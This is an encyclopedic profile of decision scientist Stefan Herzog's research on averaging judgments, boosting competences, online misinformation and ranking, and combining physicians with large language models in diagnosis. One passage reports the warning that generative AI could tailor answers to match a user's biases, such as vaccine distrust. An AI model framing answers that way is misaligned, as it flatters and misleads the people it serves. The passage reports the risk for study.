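# Stefan Herzog: decision scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development

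## Education in Basel, the move to Berlin and the first studies with Ralph Hertwig

Stefan M. Herzog is a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin who studies how to improve human judgment and decision making. Part of his research is on combining judgments from one person, from several people, or from people and AI systems. Another large part is on boosting, which means helping people decide better by strengthening their own competences. Herzog and Ralph Hertwig, who directs the center where Herzog works, have been co-authors since a 2009 paper they wrote at the University of Basel in Switzerland. In it, they proposed that a person can become more accurate by making a second guess that disagrees with the first and averaging the two.

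### Career

Herzog studied psychology, management and computer science, according to Herzog's profile on the institute's website. The University of Basel awarded Herzog a bachelor's degree in psychology in 2003, a master's in 2005 and a doctorate in 2009. Herzog stayed there until 2012 as a researcher in Cognitive and Decision Sciences, part of the psychology department, and then moved to the Center for Adaptive Rationality at the Berlin institute. Herzog has headed the center's research area "Boosting Decision Making" since 2019, became a senior research scientist in 2021, and is one of the director's deputies.

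Hertwig's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists him as assistant professor in Basel from 2003, full professor for Cognitive and Decision Sciences from 2005, and director in Berlin from 2012. Herzog's first research post was thus in the field where Hertwig held the chair, and both left for Berlin in the same year. From 2010 to 2013 they shared a Swiss National Science Foundation grant of $236,000 to develop the averaging technique from their 2009 paper.

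The Center for Adaptive Rationality studies how people use heuristics (simple decision strategies), search and learning to cope with uncertainty, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Research Centers*. Its researchers also study how these processes develop over the lifespan and work in groups, and draw conclusions meant to help citizens, patients, doctors and policy makers make better decisions.

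In 2010 the Society for Judgment and Decision Making gave Herzog its Hillel Einhorn New Investigator Award. According to Decision Science News' *Hillel Einhorn New Investigator Award for 2019*, candidates submit a manuscript and must be working toward a doctorate or have finished one within the past five years. The society has since renamed the prize the Einhorn-Hogarth New Investigator Award (Weber and Johnson, *Robin Hogarth Memorial*).

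As of March 2026, Herzog listed four current grants, one as principal investigator and three as co-principal investigator:

- HACID, an EU Horizon project on combining human and artificial intelligence in medical diagnostics and climate services (co-principal investigator).
- POLTOOLS, a German Research Foundation project on online machine tools that assist behavioral science and evidence-based policy making (principal investigator).
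- Reclaiming Autonomy Online, a Volkswagen Foundation project on the balance between human and algorithmic decision making (co-principal investigator).
- SoMe4Dem, an EU Horizon project on social media and the causal mechanisms of digital citizenship (co-principal investigator).

### Why averaging works

The first studies with Hertwig start from the wisdom of crowds, the finding that combining several independent judgments is often more accurate than the typical single judgment. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) recount the classic case in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*. Visitors to an English livestock show in 1906 guessed the weight of a slaughtered ox. Francis Galton collected 800 tickets and found that the mean guess was 1,197 pounds, while the true weight was 1,198.

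In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) explain how a set of mediocre guesses can produce a good one. They divide each estimate into the truth, a random error that changes with each attempt, and a systematic error, which is the judge's consistent tendency to guess too high or too low. Averaging cancels random errors. It also reduces systematic errors when some judges lean high and others lean low.

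Suppose an event happened in 1800. One person guesses 1780 and another guesses 1830, so they are 20 and 30 years off. Their average is 1805, which is only 5 years off. If the second person instead guesses 1770, that guess is still 30 years off, but the average is now 1775, which is 25 years off. This equals the mean of the two errors, so averaging does no better than picking one of the guesses at random. Averaging does better only when the two guesses "bracket" the truth, meaning that they fall on opposite sides of it.

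The comparison is harder for a person who has no one else to ask, because the alternative to averaging is to keep the first guess. If the first guess has a signed error of *e* and the second has a signed error of *d*, their average has an error of (*e* + *d*)/2. This is smaller in size than *e* only if *d* lies between *e* and −3*e*. For example, if the correct year is 1800 and the first guess is 1830, averaging helps when the second guess is between 1710 and 1830. A second guess of exactly 1710 gives an average of 1770, which is 30 years off, just like the first guess.

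The second guess can therefore be almost three times as wrong as the first and still help, if it errs in the other direction. If it errs in the same direction, it has to be closer to the right answer than the first. The range of helpful second guesses also shrinks as the first guess improves. For a first guess of 1805, it runs only from 1785 to 1805, so people who nearly know the answer have little to gain and can easily overshoot.

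A person who answers the same question twice tends to draw on the same knowledge and so repeat the same systematic error. To counter this, Herzog and Hertwig proposed dialectical bootstrapping, in which the person assumes that the first estimate was wrong, makes a second one, and averages the two. "Bootstrapping" alludes to Baron Münchhausen, who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair or bootstraps, and "dialectical" to Hegel's sequence of thesis, antithesis and synthesis.

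### The 2009 experiment

To test the idea, Herzog and Hertwig asked 101 Basel students to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. Ten events came from each century from the 16th to the 19th. The students did not know during the first round that there would be a second.

Fifty students then received dialectical instructions, with their first answers in view. They were told to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, work out whether these reasons suggested it was too high or too low, and give a new estimate. The other 51 students, the control group, estimated again without seeing their first answers. More accurate answers raised the students' chances of winning an iPod. The better of the two answers counted in the dialectical group, so students could make a bold second guess without lowering their chances, while in the control group the answer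 that counted was chosen at random.

First estimates were off by about 131 years on average. For each student, the researchers computed how much averaging reduced the error on each question, as a percentage of the first error, and took the median over the 40 questions. They also calculated how much students in the dialectical group would have gained by averaging their first answers with those of a random participant.

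| Second guess in the average | Gain in accuracy | Pairs that bracket the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Own guess, no special instruction | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Own guess, dialectical instruction | 4.1% | 13.6% |
| Another person's guess | 7.1% | 17.6% |

The gains rise with the bracketing rate, as the theory predicts. Of the 50 students in the dialectical group, averaging made 36 more accurate and 12 less accurate. Herzog and Hertwig concluded that a second, dialectical opinion of one's own is worth about half as much as another judge's opinion. Scientific American's *You Know More than You Think* made a stronger claim, that one head can be "nearly as good as two."

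The two groups differed in payment as well as instruction, and the payment scheme may have encouraged the dialectical group to spread its guesses. Herzog and Hertwig therefore ran a further control group of 50 people who were also paid for the better answer. Its gain was 0.7%, far below the dialectical group's 4.1%. However, only the dialectical group could see its first answers, and the new control group did not remove that difference.

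Herzog and Hertwig allowed for other instructions in their method. They reported similar gains when people forecast the 2007 Swiss parliamentary election once from their own perspective and once from that of a dissimilar person. They also cited a 2008 finding by Edward Vul and Harold Pashler that averaging two guesses helps more when there is a delay between them.

### The dispute over the measure

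In 2013 White and Antonakis, of the University of Lausanne, criticized the study in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, published in the same journal, *Psychological Science*. They accepted that averaging one's own guesses helps but disputed the claim that dialectical instructions make it help more.

They argued that the problem came from repeated answers. Students in the control group gave the same date twice in 20.2% of cases, compared with 0.7% in the dialectical group, whose instructions nearly ruled out repeats. Averaging two identical answers changes nothing, so the gain on that question is zero. Even a modest number of zeros can make a student's median gain zero. For example, if a student repeats 8 of 40 answers, gains from averaging on 17 questions and loses on 15, the changes sorted from worst to best are 15 losses, 8 zeros and 17 gains. The median is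 therefore zero, however large the gains are. In the actual data, the median was exactly zero for 29 of the 51 control students but only 2 of the 50 students in the dialectical group.

White and Antonakis preferred to compare each student's median error before and after averaging. On this measure the typical error fell from 130.9 to 125.8 years in the dialectical group and from 130.5 to 125.4 in the control group, a drop of 5.1 years in each. The further control group improved by the same amount. They tried five measures in all. The three that took the median of question-by-question changes favored the dialectical instruction, while the two that compared medians before and after showed no significant difference.

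In *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) conceded that people can profit from averaging their own guesses without dialectical instruction, and that the advantage of the instruction they had tested depends on how one measures accuracy. They rejected the demand that a measure should be independent of repeated answers. They argued that people's hesitation to change their minds is a psychological fact that belongs in the analysis. The instruction is meant to make the second guess less dependent on the first, so a low rate of repetition is a sign that it works.

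The reply gives a good reason to count unchanged answers, but it does not fix the problem with the median, which can hide real gains on all the other questions. The critics' measure is also odd, because the median error before averaging and the median error after it may come from different questions. Both measures are open to objection, so although the 2009 data support averaging within one mind, they do not settle whether the dialectical instruction adds any benefit.

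### Later tests

A second experiment, reported in *Think Twice and Then* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2014), avoided some of these difficulties. Herzog and Hertwig gave 285 Basel students 20 general knowledge questions with percentages as answers, such as the share of the world's population aged 15 or older that can read and write. Because a scale from 0 to 100 limits how much a single wild guess can distort the results, they could use the mean error instead of the median. The payment scheme was the same for everyone. One group estimated twice without special instructions. Another used the dialectical instruction for its second estimate, and a third had to consider, for both estimates, why it might be wrong.

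With plain repetition, the average was 0.14% less accurate than the first guess, a difference indistinguishable from zero. In the two dialectical groups, averaging reduced the error by about 1.9%. The authors put the probability that the dialectical groups gained more at 96%, although the 95% interval for the difference, from −0.16 to 4.05 percentage points, just includes zero. This is stronger evidence that the instruction helps than the 2009 data provide, but the effect is smaller.

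Members of the third group had to think of reasons why they might be wrong before giving their first answer. Their first answers were about 1.6 percentage points closer to the truth than those of the other groups. By comparison, averaging in the ordinary dialectical group lowered the mean error from 18.5 to 18.2 points. Most of the benefit of self-doubt seems to come from applying it before the first answer, and getting that benefit doesn't require a second guess.

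The experiment was mainly meant to find out what people do with two conflicting opinions of their own. In a last round, the students saw both of their answers and gave a final one. In the dialectical groups, 62% mostly settled on a value between their two guesses, compared with 41% in the control group. The further apart the guesses were, the more equally students weighted them, as if hedging against a large mistake. However, few simply averaged the two, and those who used a strategy other than combining them did not beat the average.

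In by far the largest test of averaging guesses from the same person, Van Dolder and van den Assem used 1.2 million guesses from three competitions that the Dutch state-owned chain Holland Casino held at the end of 2013, 2014 and 2015. Visitors competed for €100,000 by estimating how many objects were in a large container shaped like a champagne glass. Around 60,000 people a year guessed more than once. Each year, the average of their first two guesses was slightly more accurate than either guess alone.

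The comparison with real crowds was sobering. Ten guesses from one person, averaged, were worth less than the average of two guesses from two different people. A short calculation shows why more guesses do not help much. Let σ² be the variance of the random noise in one person's guesses, and τ² the variance of the personal biases that distinguish one guesser from another. An endless series of guesses by one person removes the noise but leaves the bias, τ². An average over *T* different people leaves (τ² + σ²)/*T*. (A bias that everybody shares survives either way.) The two are equal when

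*T* = 1 + σ²/τ².

The researchers shuffled the order of each person's guesses to remove the effect of learning, and found values of *T* between 1.46 and 1.57. Personal bias therefore varied about twice as much as random noise, and even unlimited guesses from one person could not match adding a second person.

Visitors to the casino were not told to contradict themselves, so their guesses do not test the dialectical method. They are relevant to its underlying idea that a second guess helps more when it depends less on the first. For guesses made at the same moment, the correlation was above 0.8 and averaging reduced the squared error by 16 to 18%. For guesses more than five weeks apart, correlations were near 0.5 and the reduction was about 30%. These percentages are not comparable with the 4.1% from 2009, because they compare the squared error of the average with the mean squared error of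 the two guesses, which it can never exceed. The informative result is that the reduction grew with the delay, but this needs some caution because the players chose when to guess again and an earlier preregistered replication study had found no benefit from waiting.

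## Boosting people's competences online, with Hertwig, Kozyreva and Lorenz-Spreen

Dialectical bootstrapping is an early example of a boost, because people can learn the technique once and then use it on their own. Herzog and Hertwig (2025) specify in their review article *Boosting* that boosts should enable informed choices in line with people's own goals and preferences. The definition goes back to a 2017 article by Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff.

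### Boosts and nudges

The review contrasts boosting with nudging, which Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularized in their 2008 book *Nudge*. A nudge changes how options are presented so that people predictably choose differently, without forbidding any option or significantly changing financial incentives. Examples include putting fruit at eye level in a canteen and enrolling staff in a pension plan unless they opt out.

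Nudges target behavior and can affect people who never notice them, whereas boosts target competences that people can choose whether to use. Boosts therefore need people's attention and cooperation. A skill learned through a boost should outlast the training, but the canteen's customers will probably return to their old choices if it moves the fruit back.

This stems from a disagreement about how well people think. Supporters of nudging draw on experiments in which people made systematic errors. Herzog and Hertwig object that many of these experiments used written scenarios with no feedback or practice. They add that earlier research, which gave people repeated experience, found them fairly good intuitive statisticians. They also cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Maier and colleagues that found no evidence for nudging after correcting for publication bias, although they accept that some nudges,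 such as defaults, work.

Boosts differ most clearly from nudges when they are long-term and teach a lasting skill. Short-term boosts help only in a particular situation, as when a health authority presents the reliability of a medical test in an easily understood format. These are close to what Sunstein calls educative nudges, such as warnings or the disclosure of information. In their table of differences, Herzog and Hertwig compare long-term boosts with noneducative nudges, which leaves out the cases where boosts and nudges are hardest to tell apart.

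People can also learn to nudge themselves. The app one sec, for example, makes users wait a few seconds before they can open apps they want to use less. After six weeks, they opened those apps 57% less often.

### A boost step by step

One of the review's examples of a long-term boost teaches people to work out what a symptom or test result means. Suppose that 10% of the walk-in patients at a clinic have sepsis. Of those with sepsis, 80% have a certain set of symptoms, and so do 10% of those without it. A patient walks in with these symptoms. How likely is sepsis? The training teaches people to replace the percentages with counts of patients, known as natural frequencies:

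1. Imagine 100 patients.
2. Divide them into 10 with sepsis and 90 without.
3. Of the 10 with sepsis, 8 have the symptoms.
4. Of the 90 without sepsis, 9 have the symptoms.
5. Altogether 17 patients have the symptoms, and 8 of them have sepsis. The probability is 8/17, or about 47%.

Bayes' theorem, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, gives the same answer: (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.47. The counts make it easier to see that even a small share of the healthy group produces many false alarms, because the group is so large. In a 2001 study, Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer taught people this method in under two hours, and three months later their performance had not dropped.

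Few other studies have checked whether boosts last, and few have tested them outside the laboratory. Boosts also demand more of people than most nudges do. Herzog and Hertwig write that a boost is unlikely to work unless people are able to learn the skill and motivated to learn and use it. They acknowledge that boosts could therefore widen inequality by helping less educated or disadvantaged people least.

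### The objection about responsibility

Nick Chater and George Loewenstein argued in 2022 that industries avoid regulation by presenting social problems as individual failures. The fossil fuel lobby, for example, promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint, and credit card companies have pushed for financial literacy lessons in schools. On this view, teaching people to cope with manipulative websites could reduce the pressure to change the websites.

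Herzog and Hertwig acknowledge the danger and describe competent citizens as "a first line of response" rather than the only one. They argue that online environments change quickly while regulation is often slow, partly because of lobbying, so it would be negligent to leave people unprepared in the meantime. They recommend combining boosts with other policies, which boosts can make more effective. Financial literacy, for instance, could lead more people to take up incentives for saving.

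This is a good answer to the charge that boosting is meant to replace regulation. But it doesn't settle the empirical question of whether boosting weakens support for regulation, because Herzog and Hertwig answer that question with an argument about what policy should look like, not with data.

### Detecting targeted advertising

Microtargeting means choosing or designing ads to match personal traits that companies infer from people's online behavior. In *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (2021), Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues tested whether a short exercise helps people recognize ads aimed at their own personality. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, the first author, now heads a computational social science group at TU Dresden. He and Herzog are listed as equal contributors. Herzog helped design the experiments, analyze the data and write the first draft, and he produced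 the figures.

The first experiment included 284 women aged 18 to 40 living in the United Kingdom. The boosting group answered eight questions about how extraverted they were, then learned whether they counted as extraverts or introverts and how they compared with other people. The control group followed the same procedure with a questionnaire about how readily they engage with technology.

All participants then saw ten beauty ads from an earlier study, five designed for extraverts ("Love the spotlight") and five for introverts ("Beauty isn't always about being on show"). For each ad, they said whether it targeted their personality type. An answer was correct if it agreed with their questionnaire result, so someone who said yes to every ad would score 50%.

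The control group got 64% right and the boosting group 90%, a difference of 26 percentage points (95% interval: 18 to 35). A second experiment, with 544 participants, tested which part of the exercise mattered. Nobody received feedback before judging the ads. Some participants only read a description of a trait, while others also filled in the questionnaire about it.

| Exercise before judging the ads | Technology (control) | Extraversion (boost) |
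|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire with feedback (first experiment) | 64% | 90% |
| Description only (second experiment) | 70% | 72% |
| Description and questionnaire, no feedback (second experiment) | 67% | 83% |

Reading about extraversion made almost no difference, but answering questions about it did. The researchers concluded that a description alone, like those some platforms give of their data use in a help page or behind a button, may not help users recognize when an ad is targeted at them.

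The 90% figure warrants some caution because participants in the boosting group had just seen their results from the questionnaire that determined the correct answers, so they only had to work out which personality type each ad was for. The second experiment tests self-reflection better, and its gain over the control questionnaire was smaller, at 15 points. Moderately extraverted women did not benefit from the questionnaire without feedback.

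The task was also easier than noticing a targeted ad in everyday life. Everyone knew from the instructions that the ads targeted different personality types. Only one trait was involved, and the test immediately followed the exercise. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues note that a practical tool would have to cover many traits and that political ads still needed testing.

They also left open whether people who spot a targeted ad are less persuaded by it. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues added a warning to political ads tailored to the viewer's personality, but the ads kept a persuasive advantage. This suggests that awareness alone gives limited protection, though it does not refute the 2021 findings, because the study tested a warning rather than training. Stephan Lewandowsky co-authored both studies.

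### Misinformation and the rules for removing it

Anastasia Kozyreva, a research scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, led a 2024 paper that brings together interventions to help people deal with online misinformation. Such interventions include short videos that expose common manipulation techniques and training in lateral reading, which means leaving an unfamiliar website to find out what others say about it. Lorenz-Spreen was the paper's second author and Herzog its third.

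Kozyreva also led *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* (2023), a study of how people weigh freedom of expression against preventing harm when judging what platforms should do. Herzog was second of seven authors. Platforms had been making content moderation decisions themselves, which in Kozyreva's view put them "in the position of arbiters of free speech" (Max Planck Society, *Free speech vs. harmful misinformation*).

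The study was a conjoint experiment, a survey method that varies several features of a hypothetical case at once to measure how each affects people's decisions. Kozyreva and colleagues showed 2,564 respondents social media posts about election denial, anti-vaccination claims, Holocaust denial and climate change denial. Respondents decided whether to remove each post and whether to penalize the account behind it.

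Kozyreva and colleagues found that most respondents preferred stopping harmful misinformation to protecting free speech, despite large differences along political lines. Respondents were more willing to remove posts and suspend accounts if the misinformation had severe consequences or the account had posted misinformation before.

These results matter for policy because moderation rules limit a basic right and need public acceptance, as co-author Mark Leiser, a specialist in internet law, argued in the University of Bristol's *Research finds public broadly favour taking action to stop spread of harmful misinformation online*. But public support does not make a rule right, and the respondents were all in the United States. The researchers also chose claims they classified as misinformation, so the survey shows little about how people want platforms to treat claims whose truth is in dispute,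 or whom they would trust to decide.

### How ranking changes beliefs

Most platforms rank posts by engagement, meaning the clicks, likes and other reactions they are likely to attract. Jason Burton of the University of Copenhagen led an experiment on how this and other ranking rules affect beliefs, with Herzog as second author and Lorenz-Spreen as third. The latest version, *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2026), appeared at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, and received an honorable mention. The detailed figures below come from an earlier conference version with the same title (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2024).

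In the first stage, about 500 US residents upvoted, downvoted or skipped posts. The 72 posts covered six topics. Three were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity, and three were predictions with a definite outcome, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. People were more likely to upvote posts that agreed with their views (57%) than posts that did not (24%), and toxic posts got more votes overall.

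In the second stage, about 1,000 new participants, half of them recruited as liberals and half as conservatives, rated their belief on each topic from 0 to 100, saw three posts about it and rated their belief again. One of five rules selected the posts:

- Random ranking picked any three posts on the topic.
- Engagement ranking picked the posts with the most votes, counting upvotes and downvotes together.
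- Personalized engagement ranking picked the posts with the most upvotes from the participant's own political side.
- Bridging ranking picked the posts with the most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes.
- Intelligence ranking picked posts that the other side upvoted and the participant's own side tended to pass on, to expose people to arguments they might otherwise miss.

The researchers measured consensus on the opinion topics by how much the variance of beliefs fell. On the predictions, they measured the accuracy of both the group's average belief and individual beliefs, using squared errors. A simple identity connects these measures:

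average individual error = error of the group's average + variance of beliefs.

Suppose a predicted event happens, so the correct belief is 100, and two people hold beliefs of 40 and 80. The group's average is 60, and its squared error is 1,600. The average individual squared error is 2,000, and the difference of 400 is the variance of their beliefs. If both people move to 60, the average individual squared error falls to 1,600, but the group's stays the same. Consensus can make individuals more accurate on average without improving the group's judgment.

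To compare the rules, the researchers repeatedly drew groups of 100 participants who had seen feeds ranked by the same rule. The table gives the probability that a group with bridging or intelligence ranking did better than a group with another rule, averaged over the three relevant topics. Values above 50% favor the rule at the top of the column.

| Compared with | Bridging: consensus | Intelligence: group accuracy | Intelligence: individual accuracy |
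|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35% | 67% | 80% |
| Engagement | 38% | 17% | 25% |
| Personalized engagement | 65% | 60% | 72% |
| Bridging | – | 57% | 59% |
| Intelligence | 33% | – | – |

Personalized engagement ranking did worst on all three measures, even though participants gave its posts the most upvotes and rated them the most insightful. Bridging ranking produced more consensus than personalized engagement ranking, but less than a random selection. Intelligence ranking was better than most rules on accuracy, but clearly worse than ordinary engagement ranking.

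Ranking by engagement was therefore harmful only when the feed favored posts that people's own side liked. In the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, Burton says that the intelligence algorithm improved accuracy compared with random and engagement-based ranking. This fits the 2024 figures only if "engagement-based" means the personalized kind.

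The percentages may also make the comparisons look more certain than they are. Each rule had only about 200 participants, so the simulated groups of 100 overlapped heavily, and the results varied widely between topics. Participants saw just three posts on each topic and did not interact with one another. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026), Lorenz-Spreen described the algorithms as highly simplified and warned that a better one would be of little value if users left the platform.

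The University of Copenhagen reports that the researchers suggested regulation may be necessary because platforms might reject alternatives that threaten their business. This is consistent with Herzog and Hertwig's answer to the objection about responsibility, since it involves changing the system as well as people's skills.

### Content tailored by generative AI

A ranking algorithm selects from existing posts, whereas generative AI can write a new answer for each user. Abels, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2025) call this new level of tailoring "hypercustomization" in *The Governance & Behavioral Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence's Hypercustomization Capabilities*. Christoph Abels was the first author and Herzog the sixth of seven.

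Training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and users' prompts can adapt a system's answers to a person's stated or implied preferences. These answers may then reinforce the person's biases and false beliefs. For example, a chatbot might detect a user's distrust of vaccines and frame its answers to match. Abels and colleagues warn that such tailoring could increase misinformation and polarization.

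Their recommendations address governance and behavioral obstacles to reducing these risks. AI applications lack transparency, and it is hard to see how they interact with their users. Users also rely on them too much, and warning messages do little to help.

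## Combining physicians and AI models in medical diagnosis, with Ralf Kurvers

Herzog has also applied the wisdom of crowds to medical diagnosis, first by combining the judgments of several doctors and later by adding AI models. His main collaborator in this work is Ralf Kurvers, a researcher at the Center for Adaptive Rationality and a member of Science of Intelligence, a research cluster in Berlin. Three of their joint papers appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*). The 2016 paper covered yes-or-no diagnoses, and the 2023 paper covered diagnoses that doctors typed in their own words. The 2025 paper combined physicians with large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to prompts.

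### Yes-or-no diagnoses

For the 2016 study, Kurvers, Herzog, Hertwig and their colleagues reused more than 20,000 diagnoses from earlier research, in which over 140 doctors had judged whether mammograms showed signs of breast cancer or moles showed signs of skin cancer. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses*, they tested two rules for combining several diagnoses into one. The majority rule takes the diagnosis that most doctors gave, and the other takes the diagnosis of the most confident doctor.

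The researchers found that a group of doctors does better than its best member only when the doctors are about equally accurate. Doing better than the best member is harder than doing better than the average member.

Suppose, for example, that three doctors make independent errors and each is right 80% of the time. All three are right in 51.2% of cases and exactly two are right in 38.4%, so the majority is right in 89.6%. If one doctor is instead right 90% of the time and the other two only 60%, the majority is right in 79.2% of cases, and patients would do better to trust the best doctor alone. Kurvers also advised relying on the best member alone when a group's members differ too much in ability.

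### Free-text diagnoses

Most diagnoses have more than two possible answers. Doctors often write a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Pooling such lists requires knowing when two doctors mean the same disease, because one may write an abbreviation and another the full name.

Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, solved this by hand. They used teaching cases from the Human Diagnosis Project (Human Dx), an online platform where physicians and medical students submit and diagnose cases, and one of the researchers compared the answers with the correct diagnosis. Individuals included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 62.5% of cases, and groups of nine did so in 85.6%.

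In *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* (2023), Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues pointed out that Barnett and colleagues had merged different names for the correct disease but not for the wrong ones. If three doctors named the correct disease in three different ways, it received three votes, but a wrong disease with three names had its votes split. The method also requires knowing the correct answer in advance, which is impossible with a new patient.

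Kurvers and colleagues therefore automated the matching with SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary. Their software first standardizes spelling, plurals and abbreviations, then looks for an entry with the same words. Each entry has an identification number and a list of synonyms, so "OSA" and "obstructive sleep apnea" lead to the same number, while the broader term "sleep apnea" has a different one. Herzog was the fifth of six authors. The last was Vito Trianni of the Italian National Research Council's Institute of Cognitive Sciences and Technologies in Rome.

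They tested the method on 1,333 Human Dx cases, each with answers from ten people. The correct diagnosis was among the top three for 46% of individuals and 76% of groups of ten. Both figures are lower than those from 2019, although the cases came from the same set of 1,572. One likely reason is that the software accepted only exact word matches and discarded the 13% of answers it could not identify. Accuracy rose when the researchers also accepted slightly broader or narrower versions of the correct diagnosis. The absolute percentages depend on how strict the matching is, but pooling produced a large gain with both methods.

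In *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (2024), Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues extended the approach to general practitioners, again with simulated groups.

### How physicians and models reach a joint diagnosis

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested what they call hybrid collectives, in which people and AI models make judgments independently and a rule combines them. Nikolas Zöller, a postdoctoral researcher at the Berlin center, was the first author, and Kurvers and Herzog are listed as equal contributors. The study was part of HACID, the EU project Trianni coordinates on combining human and artificial intelligence.

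The data were 2,133 text descriptions of patients from Human Dx and 40,762 differential diagnoses from about 3,700 physicians, most of them still in training. The method has four steps:

1. Five LLMs receive the same case descriptions as the physicians and list the five most probable diagnoses in order.
2. Software matches every diagnosis to an entry in SNOMED CT. Exact matching worked for 84% of the physicians' diagnoses and 78% of the models'. For the rest, the software chose the entry closest in meaning.
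3. Each source receives a weight based on its accuracy on one-fifth of the cases. The researchers used the other four-fifths to test the result.
4. A diagnosis at rank *r* on someone's list scores 1/*r* times that source's weight. The scores are added up, and the diagnosis with the highest total comes first.

Each source's weight starts at 1 and increases when the source correctly diagnoses a training case that others get wrong. If *n* sources diagnose a case and *k* of them are right, each correct source gains (*n* − *k*)/*n*. With three sources, one that is right alone gains 2/3, two that are right gain 1/3 each, and none gains anything when all three are right. Most physicians had diagnosed too few cases for an individual weight, so they all shared one.

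One sample case describes a 40-year-old woman with two weeks of worsening chest pain, cough and fever. It also mentions recent construction in Ohio, which could point to histoplasmosis, a lung infection caused by a soil fungus. In an invented example, a physician and two models diagnose such a patient. Each model has a weight of 1 and the physician has a weight of 0.8, since only the ratio between the weights affects the ranking. The physician lists histoplasmosis and then pneumonia. Model A lists pneumonia, bronchitis and then histoplasmosis, and model B lists bronchitis and then histoplasmosis.

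| Diagnosis | Physician (0.8) | Model A (1) | Model B (1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histoplasmosis | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.63 |
| Bronchitis | – | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Pneumonia | 0.40 | 1.00 | – | 1.40 |

Histoplasmosis wins, although neither model ranked it first. Without the physician, it would come last with a score of 0.83. If the physician's weight were below 0.67, bronchitis would win.

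### Results

The models were Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B. The accuracy figures below come from the 2024 preprint by Zöller, Berger and colleagues, *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses*.

| Source | Correct diagnosis ranked first | Correct diagnosis in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 48.7% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4 | 44.4% | 62.7% |
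| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 40.8% | 55.4% |
| Mistral Large | 38.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 23.1% | 44.8% |
| All five combined | 48.2% | 71.8% |

Combining the models clearly helped to get the correct diagnosis onto the list, but not to rank it first. Four of the five models did better than the average physician. The ensemble of all five outperformed 85% of the physicians with at least five cases, meaning that it ranked the correct diagnosis higher than the physician did more often than the reverse.

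Even so, adding a single physician improved all five models, and the weakest improved most. Adding a model also helped the physicians. A group of physicians gained more from one of the two best models than from another physician, and even Llama 2 70B, which was less accurate than the average physician, generally helped a little.

Zöller and colleagues attribute these gains to error complementarity, meaning that two sources tend to fail on different cases, so each can correct the other. They counted how often one source listed the correct diagnosis when another missed it. The ranges below cover the five models.

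| Who missed the diagnosis | Share of all cases | Who might have listed it | Share of the missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 34–54% | One physician | 30–38% |
| One model | 34–54% | Five physicians together | 55–65% |
| One physician | 49% | One model | 31–51% |
| Five physicians together | 22% | One model | 17–32% |

When a model missed the correct diagnosis, an individual physician listed it in 30% to 38% of cases, usually in first place. Physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases, so they did considerably worse on the ones that the models missed. Some cases are hard for both physicians and models, which makes their errors only partly independent.

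When two models were both wrong, they were more likely to rank the same wrong diagnosis first than a physician and a model who were both wrong. In a mixed group, votes for wrong diagnoses therefore tend to be split among several diagnoses, while votes for the correct one add up.

The scoring rule helps explain how a less accurate physician can improve a model. A model with a weight of 1 gives its five diagnoses scores of 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.2. If a physician with a weight of 0.8 names one disease that the model left out, that disease enters the list in second place and pushes out the model's fifth guess. This usually improves accuracy, because the model's last guesses add little. The fourth and fifth guesses of Claude 3 Opus together raised its accuracy by only about 3 percentage points. The model missed the correct diagnosis in about 35% of cases, and physicians ranked it first in at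 least 20% of those, which is worth about 7 points.

A physician can also change the order of a model's list. If the physician ranks the model's second diagnosis first, that diagnosis's score rises to 1.3 and it moves to the top.

### Limits of the study

Human Dx selects cases partly for their educational value, so very rare conditions and very ordinary ones may both be underrepresented. Zöller and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the physicians were wrong more often than in studies of actual clinics. They think the measured gains are probably an upper limit on what could be achieved in practice.

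The comparison between physicians and models is also uneven, because the models had to name five diagnoses while a physician could stop after one. This gave the models more chances to be right, and the physicians might have missed fewer diagnoses if they had also had to name five.

No real patients took part, and the groups existed only in simulations. The researchers did not look at treatment, or at whether the method would reduce or increase bias against disadvantaged groups. They also did not test whether doctors would follow the group's diagnosis. They might not, since in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians who had been wrong on their own adopted correct AI advice only 64% of the time.

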